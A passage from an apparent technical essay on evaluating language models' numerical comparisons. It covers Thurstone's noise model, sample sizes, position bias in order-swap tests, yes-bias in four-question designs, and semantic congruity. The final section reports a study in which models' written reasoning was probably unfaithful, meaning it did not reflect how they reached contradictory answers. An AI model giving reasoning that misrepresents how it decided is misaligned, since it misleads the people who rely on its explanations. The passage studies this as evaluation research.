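For example, suppose wording effects have a standard deviation of 0.12 and sampling noise has one of 0.09, giving a combined standard deviation of 0.15. Averaging a hundred replies to a single wording leaves an error of 0.12, because all the replies share the same wording effect. Averaging ten replies to each of ten wordings uses the same number of replies and leaves an error of 0.04. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides the error in model evaluations in general in a similar way, and adds that such averaging doesn't remove the effects of the temperature, the model or the scoring method. An evaluator should therefore report how the results change with those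 choices.

### Thurstone's model of comparison

The standard model of noisy comparisons comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone wanted to explain why people who repeatedly compare the same two things, such as two samples of handwriting, don't always choose the same one. He proposed that each sample produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person chooses whichever sample makes the stronger impression at the time. In this account, a language model asked which of two rivers is longer recalls a length for each, with some random error, and chooses the river with the larger recalled length.

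Let μ_a and μ_b be the average logs of the two recalled values, σ_a and σ_b their standard deviations, and r the correlation between the two errors within one comparison. The chance that a wins is

P(a beats b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b² − 2rσ_aσ_b))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the errors are uncorrelated and both entities have the same spread σ, which is Thurstone's simplest case, the formula becomes

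P(a beats b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / (σ√2))

Take two rivers of 1,000 and 1,200 km. A model recalls each without stable error and with a log standard deviation of 0.15, so about two-thirds of its replies fall within roughly 15% of the true length. The gap between the logs is ln 1.2 = 0.182, and σ√2 is 0.212:

P(correct order) = Φ(0.182 / 0.212) = Φ(0.86) = 0.805

One draw of each length therefore puts the rivers in the right order about 80% of the time. Now the evaluator asks for both lengths, and then asks for the comparison in a fresh conversation, where the model recalls both lengths again. The two orders match if both are right or both are wrong:

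0.805² + 0.195² = 0.648 + 0.038 = 0.686

This model's comparisons would contradict its own stated lengths 31% of the time, even though it only recalls lengths and compares them. That rate depends heavily on the spread.

| Log standard deviation of each recalled length | One draw gives the right order | Two independent draws agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 99% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.15 | 80% | 69% |
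| 0.30 | 67% | 56% |

The last column gives the upper limit on agreement for this pair, given the noise, if the evaluator takes one value per river. Averaging many stated lengths raises the limit only to the value in the middle column, because the average will almost always put the rivers in the right order but each comparison still depends on a single new draw. For a set of pairs, the limit is the average of the limits for each pair, and it is higher if the set contains many pairs whose two values are far apart.

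The correlation r can also move the comparison answers away from these figures. Thurstone thought r could be positive, because a person in a generous mood might rate both handwriting samples higher, or negative, because a contrast between the samples might push the impressions apart. A comparison question names both rivers in one prompt, so something in that prompt might raise or lower both recalled lengths. Values from separate conversations can't share an error in this way. The model in the example would compare the rivers correctly 89% of the time with r = 0.5 and 76% of the time with r = −0.5.

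### Testing answers against the prediction

To test a model against this prediction, an evaluator can proceed as follows.

1. Sample each entity's value many times, in separate conversations and several wordings.
2. Match every value for a with every value for b, and calculate the share of matches in which a's value is larger, counting ties as half. This share, p, is the predicted chance that the model answers a.
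3. Sample the comparison answer m times, half of them with the names in each order, and count the answers for a. Call this number y.
4. Add up the differences between observed and predicted answers over all pairs, and divide by their standard deviation:

Z = (sum of (y − mp)) / √(sum of mp(1 − p))

Here a should be the entity that ranks first in a separate batch of value samples, since choosing it from the samples used to estimate p would bias p upwards. A Z below about −2 then means that the comparisons agree with the values less often than expected from noise alone. The formula leaves out the error in p, so simulating the whole procedure is safer when there are few value samples.

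A check that takes fewer queries uses only two values per entity, obtained with different wordings. The evaluator orders every pair once by the first set of values and once by the second, and counts how often the two orders match. If a comparison is one more draw from the process that produced the values, comparison answers should match either set about as often as the sets match each other.

A result below the prediction shows that something besides this variation in recall affects the answers, possibly a shortcut or an error in the comparing step. A result above the prediction is still compatible with recall-then-compare, because sampling noise arises when the system picks output tokens, and a network might compare the centres of its two distributions before then.

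This model also predicts that pairwise and numerical accuracy will be equal, because both depend on one draw per entity. Lehmann and colleagues found that numerical accuracy was consistently higher, so variation in recall can't fully explain their results unless the values they scored were less noisy than the ones the language models used in comparisons. They may have been, because the researchers kept the most confident of three values for each entity. Comparing those three values with each other would have been an easier way to check how much recall varies.

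In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested repeated comparisons without using recalled values. They asked seven open models to compare 50 US cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life, covering all 1,225 pairs in each set, with four prompt variants and both orders. They used each city's overall share of wins to estimate how often it should beat each other city if the model had one ranking plus noise, and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from those estimates. In nearly all cases, the real answers departed from a single ranking more than the simulated ones did, even within one prompt variant and one order.

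However, their test assumes equal noise for every item, whereas Thurstone's general formula allows each item its own spread. Suppose city A is 10% larger than B and B is 10% larger than C, and a model recalls A and B with a spread of 0.05 but C with a spread of 0.4. The model then ranks A above B 91% of the time, but ranks A above the smaller C only 68% of the time. With equal noise, it would rank A above C at least as often as above B. Uneven knowledge could therefore explain some of the departures that Chawla and colleagues found.

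It would not easily explain the result reported for Denver, the 19th-largest US city. A mixture of several rankings best fitted the answers of DeepSeek-R1 14B, a 2025 model. Denver came third in two of these rankings, which had a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the ranking with the most weight. If the populations the model recalls for Denver also have two peaks, a normal curve describes them badly. The matching in step 2 still works, because it assumes no particular shape.

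### Mode, mean and probability

With many samples of each value, there are at least three ways to decide which entity ranks first according to the model's values. Suppose a model gives river A's length as 1,000 km in 60% of replies and 1,400 km in the other 40%, and always gives 1,100 km for river B.

| Scoring rule | River A | River B | Longer river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode (the most frequent value) | 1,000 km | 1,100 km | B |
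| Mean | 1,160 km | 1,100 km | A |
| Probability of the larger draw | 40% | 60% | B |

The probability is the right choice for the test above because it predicts how often single answers should pick each item. The mean uses all the samples but is sensitive to outliers. If 19 replies give 1,000 km and one gives a million because the model answered in metres, the mean is 50,950 km, while the median is still 1,000 km.

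Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared these rules on judgments of text quality. Each model scored two responses separately on a scale of 1 to 9. A judgment counted as right if the response that people preferred got the higher score, and as half right if the scores tied. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o was right 84.0% of the time by the mode, 88.0% by the mean and 87.8% by the probability. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.2%, 79.3% and 78.9%.

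Ties explain nearly all of the mode's disadvantage. GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of pairs, and comparing means gave the correct answer on 72% of those pairs, which accounts for 3.7 of the 4 points between the two rules. River lengths can take many more values than ratings on a nine-point scale, so the mode's disadvantage should be smaller for them unless the model rounds heavily.

Greedy decoding returns something close to the mode of the model's answer distribution and discards the rest. A model with a 99% chance of answering 1,000 km and a model with a 35% chance may both give that answer every time. The result isn't always the most probable number, because greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. If four lengths that start with the token "1" have a 15% chance each and 980 has a 40% chance, greedy decoding chooses "1" first, because the four lengths total 60%. It then gives one of those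 lengths, although 980 is the most probable complete answer.

The variation is still present in the network under greedy decoding. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained small predictors on the internal states of language models that were forecasting numbers. The predictors could estimate properties of the output distribution, such as its mean, median and quantiles, from those states alone. The variation reappears in the model's answers when a new wording shifts the probabilities enough to make another number the most probable.

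Written reasoning can hide variation in a similar way. When GPT-4o explained its judgment before giving a score, the standard deviation of its scores fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute this to the model committing to one line of reasoning. If the model generated its reasoning again, it might reach a different score.

### How widely recalled values vary

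Lehmann and colleagues measured variation across their three value wordings with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For small spreads, it almost equals the log standard deviation, so 0.15 means about the same on both scales. For example, replies of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 give a coefficient of about 0.4. Because decoding was greedy, the differences come from the wording, not from sampling.

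The coefficient was generally lower for larger models, though the results appear only as plots. It was higher where a model's comparisons followed surface cues instead of its stated values, most clearly in the largest models. Part of the spread arises because the team entered a zero when a wording produced no number. A model that answers 1,000 twice and fails once therefore gets a coefficient of 0.71, well above that of the model that answers 500, 1,000 and 1,500. This inflates the spread of models that often fail to give a number, such as Llama3-8B.

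An evaluator could also ask for several values at once. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models including OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for five weighted estimates of factual quantities in a single reply, and used the log standard deviation of the five to measure their spread. This takes one reply per question, but the five estimates are not independent draws, and asking for five may itself make the model spread them out.

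A single reply may also understate the variation. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small commercial models for ranges that should contain the right order of magnitude 99% of the time, but the ranges contained it about 65% of the time. The researchers suggest that a model draws on only part of its full distribution in each query, and that this part changes between queries. If so, five estimates from one reply would be closer together than five from separate conversations.

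For GPT-4o-mini, the team also built ranges from the probabilities of the output tokens. At the 99% level, these ranges contained the answer 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the ranges the model stated. The token probabilities therefore reflected the model's uncertainty more accurately, but still understated it.

### How many samples and pairs

The number of samples needed depends on whether the evaluator wants to judge one pair or a whole set. For one pair, the standard error of an observed share p from m comparison answers is √(p(1 − p)/m). At p = 0.8, this is 13 percentage points with 10 answers and 4 with 100, and a 95% margin of error of 5 points takes about 250 answers. The predicted share also has a standard error, which in the river example is about 6 points with 25 sampled values per river and about 3 with 100.

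Estimating the spread of replies also takes more than a few replies. If the true log standard deviation of replies about a river is 0.15, an estimate from three replies will usually fall between 0.02 and 0.29, and one from 25 replies between 0.11 and 0.19. A coefficient of variation from three wordings is therefore nearly useless for a single river, although an average over a thousand rivers can still show a trend.

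For a whole set, the number of pairs matters more than the number of answers per pair. With an agreement rate near 70% and one answer per pair, about 320 independent pairs give a 95% margin of 5 points, and about 900 give a margin of 3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points from a known ceiling, an evaluator needs about 660 pairs. If the ceiling comes from the check with two values per entity, the evaluator could need up to twice as many pairs.

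Suppose an evaluator can collect 1,200 comparison answers, and the chance of agreement varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 25 points. Asking about 100 pairs twelve times each gives a standard error of 2.7 points, while asking about 1,200 pairs once each gives 1.3. An evaluator who treated the repeated answers as independent would wrongly report 1.3 for the first design too. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) avoided this error. It collected five replies on each of 520 scenarios and treated the scenarios, not the 2,600 replies, as the independent units.

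Pairs that share an entity aren't fully independent, since one wrongly recalled river length can affect every pair that includes that river. An evaluator can allow for this by repeatedly drawing a random sample of entities with replacement, recalculating the agreement rate on their pairs each time, and using the spread of the results as the margin of error.

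## Swapping the order of the two entities

A model's answer can also depend on which entity the question names first. In a swap test, an evaluator asks about each pair in both orders, each time in a fresh conversation. A pair flips if the two answers name different entities. The flip rate is the share of pairs that flip, and it equals 1 minus Liu and colleagues' commutativity score.

A model that flips on a pair has chosen the same position twice, either the first name both times or the second name both times. The flip rate doesn't show which. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, worked out how flips and position preferences are related in multiple-choice tests. With only two names, their result becomes

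share of answers naming the first entity = 1/2 + flip rate × (f − 1/2)

where f is the share of flipped pairs on which the model chose the first name both times. If 20% of pairs flip and the model always favours the first name, 60% of all answers name the first entity. If half of the flips go each way, the share is 50%, and an evaluator who looked only at that share would find no effect of order at all.

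*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that, in two political-science studies, the JEV model changed its choice of winner on 8.8% and 8.5% of pairs when the order was swapped. It favoured the second item in one study and had almost no overall preference for either position in the other. Random variation probably explains few of these flips, because the model chose the same winner 98.6% of the time when the researchers repeated 493 requests word for word.

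### Positions and labels

Many tests label the options, as in "A) the Danube, B) the Rhine", and ask for a letter. A model that prefers the letter A will then seem to prefer whichever river is listed first. Swapping the rivers while keeping A first can't separate these two preferences, so the evaluator also has to list B before A in some questions.

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, asked the June 2023 version of GPT-4 which of two sets of items was closer to a third, varying the order and labels of the two sets independently. The model chose the set listed first 63% of the time overall, and when the sets were lettered it chose B over C 74% of the time. It chose the first set 54% of the time with letters and 73% with symbols such as % and *, so weakening the label cue apparently strengthened the effect of order. Telling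 the model that the order and labels were random did not help.

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, had more success by putting the same dash in front of every option and asking for the full text of the answer. Across 13 open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, this cut the variance in accuracy between orders to about a third of its original value. Lehmann and colleagues also used no labels and asked for the entity's name, so the order effects in their experiment can't come from a preference for a letter.

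### The additive model

The simplest model of position bias adds it to the evidence:

log-odds of choosing the first-named entity = d + b

Here d is the evidence that the first-named entity is larger, and b is the position bias, positive if the model favours the first name and negative if it favours the second. Statisticians have long used the same idea for home advantage in sport. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits it to Davidson and Beaver (1977), who multiplied the home team's strength by a constant, which is equivalent to adding b on the log-odds scale.

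Swapping the names reverses the sign of d but leaves b as it is. Let x be the log-odds of choosing the Danube when it comes first, and y the log-odds of choosing the Rhine when the Rhine comes first. Then

x = d + b and y = −d + b

so that

d = (x − y)/2 and b = (x + y)/2

In the earlier example of a model that was right in only one order, d is 0.5 in favour of the Danube and b is 1. The Danube's log-odds are 1.5 when it comes first, so the model chooses it 82% of the time, and −0.5 when it comes second, so the model chooses it 38% of the time. Working backwards, x = 1.5 and y = 0.5 give d = 0.5 and b = 1 again.

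Under greedy decoding, the pair flips whenever b is larger than d in absolute value. With sampling, some flips happen by chance. At a temperature of 1, sampling one answer for each order in the example would give different rivers 58% of the time. Two answers sampled for the same order would also differ, on average 38% of the time, so only the excess over 38% is evidence of position bias. If b were zero, both figures would be 47%.

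Besides evidence about length, the term d includes anything else that stays with an entity when the order is swapped, such as its fame and the model's general tendency to produce its name. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, makes this objection to simple swap tests and shows how to address it in a different task. Fitch gave Google's Gemma 4-e4b two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and varied both the order of the documents and which document recommended which word. Fitch could then subtract the model's preference for the word itself. For rivers, asking which one is shorter allows a similar subtraction.

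A model's b can vary with the format of the task. Fitch measured it in ten formats of the same task and found that it always favoured the first document, but its size ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 in log-odds. A pair with d = 0.5 would therefore be stable in the format with the weakest bias but flip in the one with the strongest. Models also differ greatly from one another. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first in both orders on one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38. An evaluator should therefore estimate b separately for each model, wording and attribute.

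### Flips on close pairs

If b is roughly constant within a test, flips should be concentrated in pairs where d is small. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (September 2026) has data that can test this prediction, though for rated texts rather than recalled facts. Six models compared 200 school texts, which teachers had compared in pairs for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays, which human graders had scored from 1 to 6. Each model saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the flip rates for the roughly one-quarter of pairs closest in the human ratings and the quarter farthest apart, and the share of all flips that favoured the text shown first.

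| Model | School texts: closest | School texts: farthest | Flips favouring first text | Essays: closest | Essays: farthest | Flips favouring first essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 28% | 10% | 61% | 26% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 4% | 97% | 38% | 16% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 30% | 8% | 89% | 35% | 6% | 2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 27% | 3% | 89% | 23% | 6% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 91% | 54% | 100% | 81% | 47% | 100% |
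| Gemma-3-12B | 43% | 4% | 99% | 22% | 5% | 86% |

Every model flipped more often on close pairs, in both sets of texts. Random variation would also produce that pattern, but it would split the flips about evenly between the two positions. Only GPT-5.4-nano came near an even split, and only on the school texts. Most of the flips therefore look like the effect of position bias when the evidence is weak. Four of the six models favoured the first text in one set and the second in the other, which again shows that b depends on the task.

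The human ratings only approximate d. A model may judge two texts almost equal when people rate them far apart, which could explain why GPT-5.4-mini still flipped on 16% of the most distant essay pairs. Ok and colleagues used a measure closer to d, the difference in probability between a model's two leading answers to a multiple-choice question. They tested 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks. When a question that flips is paired with one that doesn't, the one that flips has the smaller difference about 85% of the time.

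Models should change their choice particularly often on pairs without a right answer. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) had models compare the options of exam questions two at a time in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*. When the order was swapped, GPT-4o changed its choice on 33% of pairs and Qwen-1.5-110B on 17%. Each question had four options, so half of the possible pairs consisted of two wrong answers, and the model may have had little reason to prefer either.

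Lehmann and colleagues found that order was the strongest surface cue among factual pairs. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger entity was in the position the model tends to pick. The difference in accuracy between the two orders can't exceed the flip rate. If that model was right 67% of the time in one order and 33% in the other, it must have changed its answer on at least a third of the pairs.

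### Position bias in newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer through all four positions in MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and measured the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions. When the models answered directly, the difference was 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the difference to 5.1 for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4 but left it at 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias.

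However, these numbers can fall without any change in b. A model that knows more has a larger d on most questions, so the same bias changes fewer answers. High accuracy also limits the flip rate. Each flipped pair has one right and one wrong answer, so a model that is right 95% of the time over both orders can flip on at most 10% of pairs. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites Tamba's test of four commercial models, which could detect position bias only where accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. A swap test on a current model should therefore use pairs the model finds hard, such as little-known rivers of similar length. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a 20.8-point difference between positions even with step-by-step reasoning.

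### Causes

The networks' architecture may be part of the explanation. Most language models use causal masking, which lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that this shifts attention towards the beginning of a text as the number of layers grows, because later tokens keep drawing on representations that already contain the early ones. Positional encodings, which give the network information about the distance between tokens, partly offset the effect. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) also includes the connections that carry each token's own state from layer to layer, and finds that these influences together often favour both ends of a text over its middle.

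*Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained networks to recall lists to test how a network's design affects which items it favours. A network that processed the list in one direction favoured the first items, while T5, which reads its input in both directions, did not. The paper also links a preference for recent items to the training data, where the information a model needs has often just appeared.

It's unclear how much of this applies to a one-line question with two names. Attention patterns show how information moves through a network, but *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) points out that they don't measure how much a token affects the final answer. A general preference for early text also doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.4-mini favoured the first school text but the second essay. The rest of the prompt can also change the size of the bias. When Li and colleagues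 put five solved examples before each question, the difference between positions for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points.

### What averaging repairs

The usual correction is to ask in both orders and average each entity's two probabilities. In the Danube example, this gives the Danube (82% + 38%)/2 = 60%, so it is taken as the answer. If the additive model holds, the average favours the same entity as d, however large b is.

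Averaging the probabilities understates the evidence, though. With b = 0, the model would choose the Danube 62% of the time. With b = 3, the averaged probability falls to 52%, although d hasn't changed. *DIAL* (2026) warns that averaged probabilities generally don't fit a model in which each item has a single score, for this reason. Averaging the log-odds avoids the problem, since (x − y)/2 equals d. An evaluator who sees only greedy answers can't compute either average and has to count each flipped pair as a tie.

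Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the number of questions. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) proposes asking only one question per pair, then estimating a single bias term from the whole set and subtracting it. This works to the extent that the bias is the same for all pairs. In the multiple-choice tests by Ok and colleagues, dividing out a model's average preference for each letter left the flip rate almost unchanged, while combining each order with its reverse removed about a third of the flips.

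A third option is to ask about each pair once, in random order. Individual answers are still as biased as before, but an entity that appears in many pairs gains from its position about as often as it loses. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) shows that the effect of position on an item's overall score shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons.

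None of these methods corrects d. If the model favours the wrong river on average across both orders, the corrected answer is also wrong, but it no longer changes with the order. Ok and colleagues observed this on questions with three or more options. Combining each order with its reverse raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, but it also raised the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order by 6.2 points.

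### What a flip says about knowledge

A flip under greedy decoding shows that b outweighs d for that pair, but d may still be nonzero. In the example, the model leaned towards the correct river but still named the wrong one when the Rhine came first. The same model might give both lengths correctly if asked for them.

A model that often flips can still have a lot of information about the correct ranking. Gemma-3-4B flipped on 78% of all pairs of school texts and GPT-5.4-nano on only 22%, yet the rankings computed from their answers in both orders correlated almost equally well with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Across the six models and two sets of texts, ranking accuracy correlated strongly with stability on the most distant pairs (0.90) but only weakly with stability on the closest ones (0.25). Likewise, flips on pairs of rivers with very different lengths are more worrying than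 flips on near-ties, because the model either lacks strong evidence that should be easy to have or fails to use it.

If a model picks the same entity in both orders, this shows only that its preference between the two entities (d) outweighs its bias toward one position (b). That preference may have nothing to do with recalled values. For example, a model that relies on fame alone will pass the swap test on every pair where the difference in fame outweighs b.

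Lehmann and colleagues took comparisons that matched both the model's stated values and the prediction from surface cues, and repeated the questions with the names reversed. OLMo2-32B and Mistral-24B kept their answer in roughly 80% of cases, while smaller models such as Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo2-7B often switched. In about 30% of cases for almost all models, the cue-based prediction changed after the swap but the model's answer did not. The researchers interpret these answers as based on the model's numerical knowledge. The swap shows that the answers didn't depend on position, but they could also have come from a stored ordering of the entities, which would produce the same answer after a swap.

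## Asking for the larger, the smaller, or a yes or no

If a model says the Danube is longer than the Rhine when asked which river is longer, it should name the Rhine when asked which is shorter. Swapping the order of the names in either question should not change the answer. In a yes-or-no question, however, swapping the names should change it. "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" and "Is the Rhine longer than the Danube?" must get one Yes and one No, unless the rivers are equally long, in which case both answers should be No.

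Asking for both the longer and the shorter river allows the subtraction mentioned earlier, which removes a model's general preference for producing a name. Let x_L be the log-odds of "Danube" over "Rhine" when the question asks for the longer river, and x_S the log-odds when it asks for the shorter, each averaged over both orders to cancel position bias. A preference g for the name "Danube" raises both, while evidence d that the Danube is longer raises the first and lowers the second:

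x_L = g + d and x_S = g − d

so that d = (x_L − x_S)/2 and g = (x_L + x_S)/2. The subtraction doesn't remove fame as a cue to length. A model that takes famous rivers to be long will also name the less famous one as the shorter, and that tendency stays in d.

### Four yes-or-no questions

Yes-or-no questions introduce a bias toward answering Yes. Two questions are too few to separate this bias from the other effects, but four are enough for a simple model. Let A be the river that is actually longer, and let q be the log-odds of Yes over No. In the table, k is the yes-bias, f is a tendency to judge the first-named river longer, d is the evidence that A is longer, and c is how much stronger that evidence is in "longer" questions than on average.

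| Question | Log-odds of Yes | Example | Chance of Yes | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is A longer than B? | k + f + d + c | 0.7 | 67% | Yes |
| 2. Is B longer than A? | k + f − d − c | −1.7 | 15% | No |
| 3. Is A shorter than B? | k − f − d + c | −1.9 | 13% | No |
| 4. Is B shorter than A? | k − f + d − c | −0.3 | 43% | Yes |

Adding and subtracting the four log-odds isolates each term:

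k = (q1 + q2 + q3 + q4)/4 = −0.8

f = (q1 + q2 − q3 − q4)/4 = 0.3

d = (q1 − q2 − q3 + q4)/4 = 1.0

c = (q1 − q2 + q3 − q4)/4 = 0.2

Under greedy decoding, this model answers Yes, No, No and No. Its answers to the two "longer" questions are consistent and correct, but its answers to the two "shorter" questions imply that neither river is shorter than the other. An evaluator who had asked only questions 3 and 4 might conclude that the model had no information about which river was longer, although d clearly favours the right one. In the "shorter" questions, the combined bias k − f is −1.1, which outweighs the evidence d − c of 0.8. In the "longer" questions, the bias is −0.5 and the evidence is 1.2.

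The contrast c tests whether the model discriminates better in one direction. But c is also affected by any tendency to say Yes when river A is the subject, since A is the subject of questions 1 and 3. If a model tends to say Yes about famous rivers, and famous rivers tend to be long, c will be positive for that reason alone. Pairs in which the shorter river is more famous can reveal this bias.

The contrast f has a similar weakness, because a model that answers Yes more often to questions with "longer" than to questions with "shorter" produces the same pattern. "Compared with the Rhine, is the Danube longer?" means the same as question 1 but names the Rhine first. Adding questions like this separates the effect of name order from the effect of using "longer" or "shorter".

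### Whether models lean towards Yes or No

People tend to agree with whatever a survey question proposes, which researchers call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested for the same tendency in five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, on classification tasks with legal texts. One version of each prompt offered two options, such as "valid" and "void", and another asked whether the first option was correct. On 3,394 English questions, GPT-4o rejected the first option 37% of the time when it saw both options and 63% of the time when it had to answer yes or no. The other four models also rejected the first option more often in the yes-or-no version. Braun concludes that in English the models tend to answer no, whether that means agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

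Pairing questions with opposite meanings gives a different reading of the same counts. Braun also asked "Do you agree that...?" and "Do you disagree that...?" about every item. An unbiased model would say Yes to one question in each pair, and so to half of all the questions. GPT-4o said Yes to 49% of them, while the other four models leaned towards Yes, at between 60% and 65%. Braun instead compared the number of Noes in each version with the number of rejections in the two-option version, but a No to "Do you disagree?" accepts the first option. A preference for the option listed first may also have made acceptance look too common in the two-option version.

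The direction of the bias can also depend on the rest of the conversation. *AMEL* (2026) found that earlier judgments in a conversation pushed models towards No even when those judgments were evenly split between Yes and No. Each of the four questions therefore needs its own conversation. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about matters of taste, and they more often answered No to both sides when the question named both options. Two Noes may be a refusal to rank on a matter of taste, but at least one must be wrong when the questions compare the lengths of two rivers that differ in length.

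Wording has a large effect even when a model recalls the values correctly. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked Llama3-8B yes-or-no questions about which of two people was born first, using only people whose birth years it had given correctly. Its accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 75.6% across ten wordings. A model that always answers Yes scores 50% if half of the right answers are Yes, so a low score may come from a strong bias, a failure to compare, or both. The four-question design would distinguish these causes.

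### Why the smaller entity may be harder to name

Most models Lehmann and colleagues tested were less accurate when asked for the smaller entity than when asked for the larger. The gap was narrower in larger models and negligible for Qwen3-32B, though the paper shows the size of the gap only in a plot.

As with order swaps, a gap in accuracy between asking for the larger and asking for the smaller sets a minimum for the share of pairs on which the model contradicts itself. Equal accuracy doesn't show that the model is consistent. If each pair were presented in both orders, a model that always named the first entity would score 50% on each question, but it would contradict itself on every pair by naming the same entity as both the larger and the smaller.

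Rarer wording is one possible cause of the gap. People probably write more about which mountain is higher than about which is lower, so a model's training data contains fewer comparisons of the second kind. Some of the prompts were also worded unusually, such as "Which mountain stands lower?"

A model might also treat "shorter" as the reverse of "longer", so that it has to find the longer river and then choose the other one. A small model could make a mistake at this extra step. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) reports something similar for negation, though the parallel is loose because "shorter" contains no "not". Two models judged whether a claim was true given an assumption, and either statement could be affirmative or negative. Qwen3-8B was nearly perfect in all combinations, but the smaller Phi-4 Mini was less accurate when negatives appeared.

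The comparative word itself can pull the answer towards it. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, gave six models 300 short problems about two people, such as how many hours each spent on a task. The model had to say whether the second person's total was "more", "less" or "equal". All the numbers were in the prompt, so poor recall of facts could not explain the errors. For each label, the team calculated

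directional error = (times the model wrongly chose the label) / (times the label was wrong)

With neutral wording, this error for "more" ranged from 26% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 93% for Qwen2.5-3B. Adding the word "more" to the prompt raised it for most models, while adding "less" made wrong "less" answers more common. Larger models generally drifted less. In the four-question design, a tendency to answer with whichever word the question contains would appear as a positive yes-bias, and a preference for "more" regardless of wording would appear in f. A model with that preference might sometimes name the larger entity when asked for the smaller.

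In people, the effect of a question's direction depends on the size of the things compared. According to *Enhancing semantic congruity effects with category-contingent comparative judgments*, people pick the smaller of two small things faster than the larger, and the larger of two large things faster than the smaller. Psychologists call this the semantic congruity effect. It is odd because identifying the smaller of two things also identifies the larger.

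In *Time to Decide?*, Frosch, McCloy and colleagues (2014) asked seventy participants, who mostly didn't know the cities' populations, to compare pairs of Canadian cities. One group chose the larger city and the other chose the smaller. The researchers assumed that people take familiar cities to be large, and the choices were consistent with this. Participants chose the city they recognized 85% of the time when asked for the larger, and the one they didn't recognize 73% of the time when asked for the smaller.

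| Question | Recognized both cities | Recognized neither |
|---|---|---|
| Which is larger? | 1,365 ms | 1,460 ms |
| Which is smaller? | 1,677 ms | 1,552 ms |

The usual explanation is that the question sets a reference point. A person asked for the larger of two German cities might start from Berlin, the largest. Hamburg and Munich, which rank second and third, are then easier to tell apart than Düsseldorf and Bremen, which rank ninth and tenth, because a ratio of 2 to 3 is easier to distinguish than a ratio of 9 to 10. A person asked for the smaller city might instead start from Duisburg, which ranks eleventh. This reverses the ratios and makes Düsseldorf and Bremen the easier pair.

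This gives a way to test the explanations on language models. Rarer wording or an extra reversing step should make c positive for pairs of all sizes. A congruity effect should make it positive for pairs of long rivers and negative for pairs of short ones. Lehmann and colleagues report the gap by attribute and not by the size of the entities, so their results can't show which explanation is right. If there is a congruity effect, its positive and negative values could even cancel out in an average.

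### Contradictions with written reasons

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these yes-or-no tests in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, and had the models reason in writing before they answered. They built 4,834 pairs of questions from 29 sets of facts, including book lengths, film release dates and the latitudes of places. Each pair consisted of "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", or the same with "smaller", so the correct answer was Yes to one question and No to the other.

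The team chose fairly obscure entities, required at least two sources for each value, and kept pairs whose values differed by 5% to 25% of the attribute's full range. They also used a language model to discard ambiguous questions. One researcher checked a sample of the remaining pairs by hand, and about 2% still seemed ambiguous. This filtering had a large effect. In earlier versions of the dataset, between 3.2% and 19.6% of pairs counted as contradictory, depending on the model.

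Each of 15 commercial and open models, plus one base model, answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. A pair counted as unfaithful, meaning that the written reasoning probably didn't reflect how the model reached its answer, if it met three criteria:

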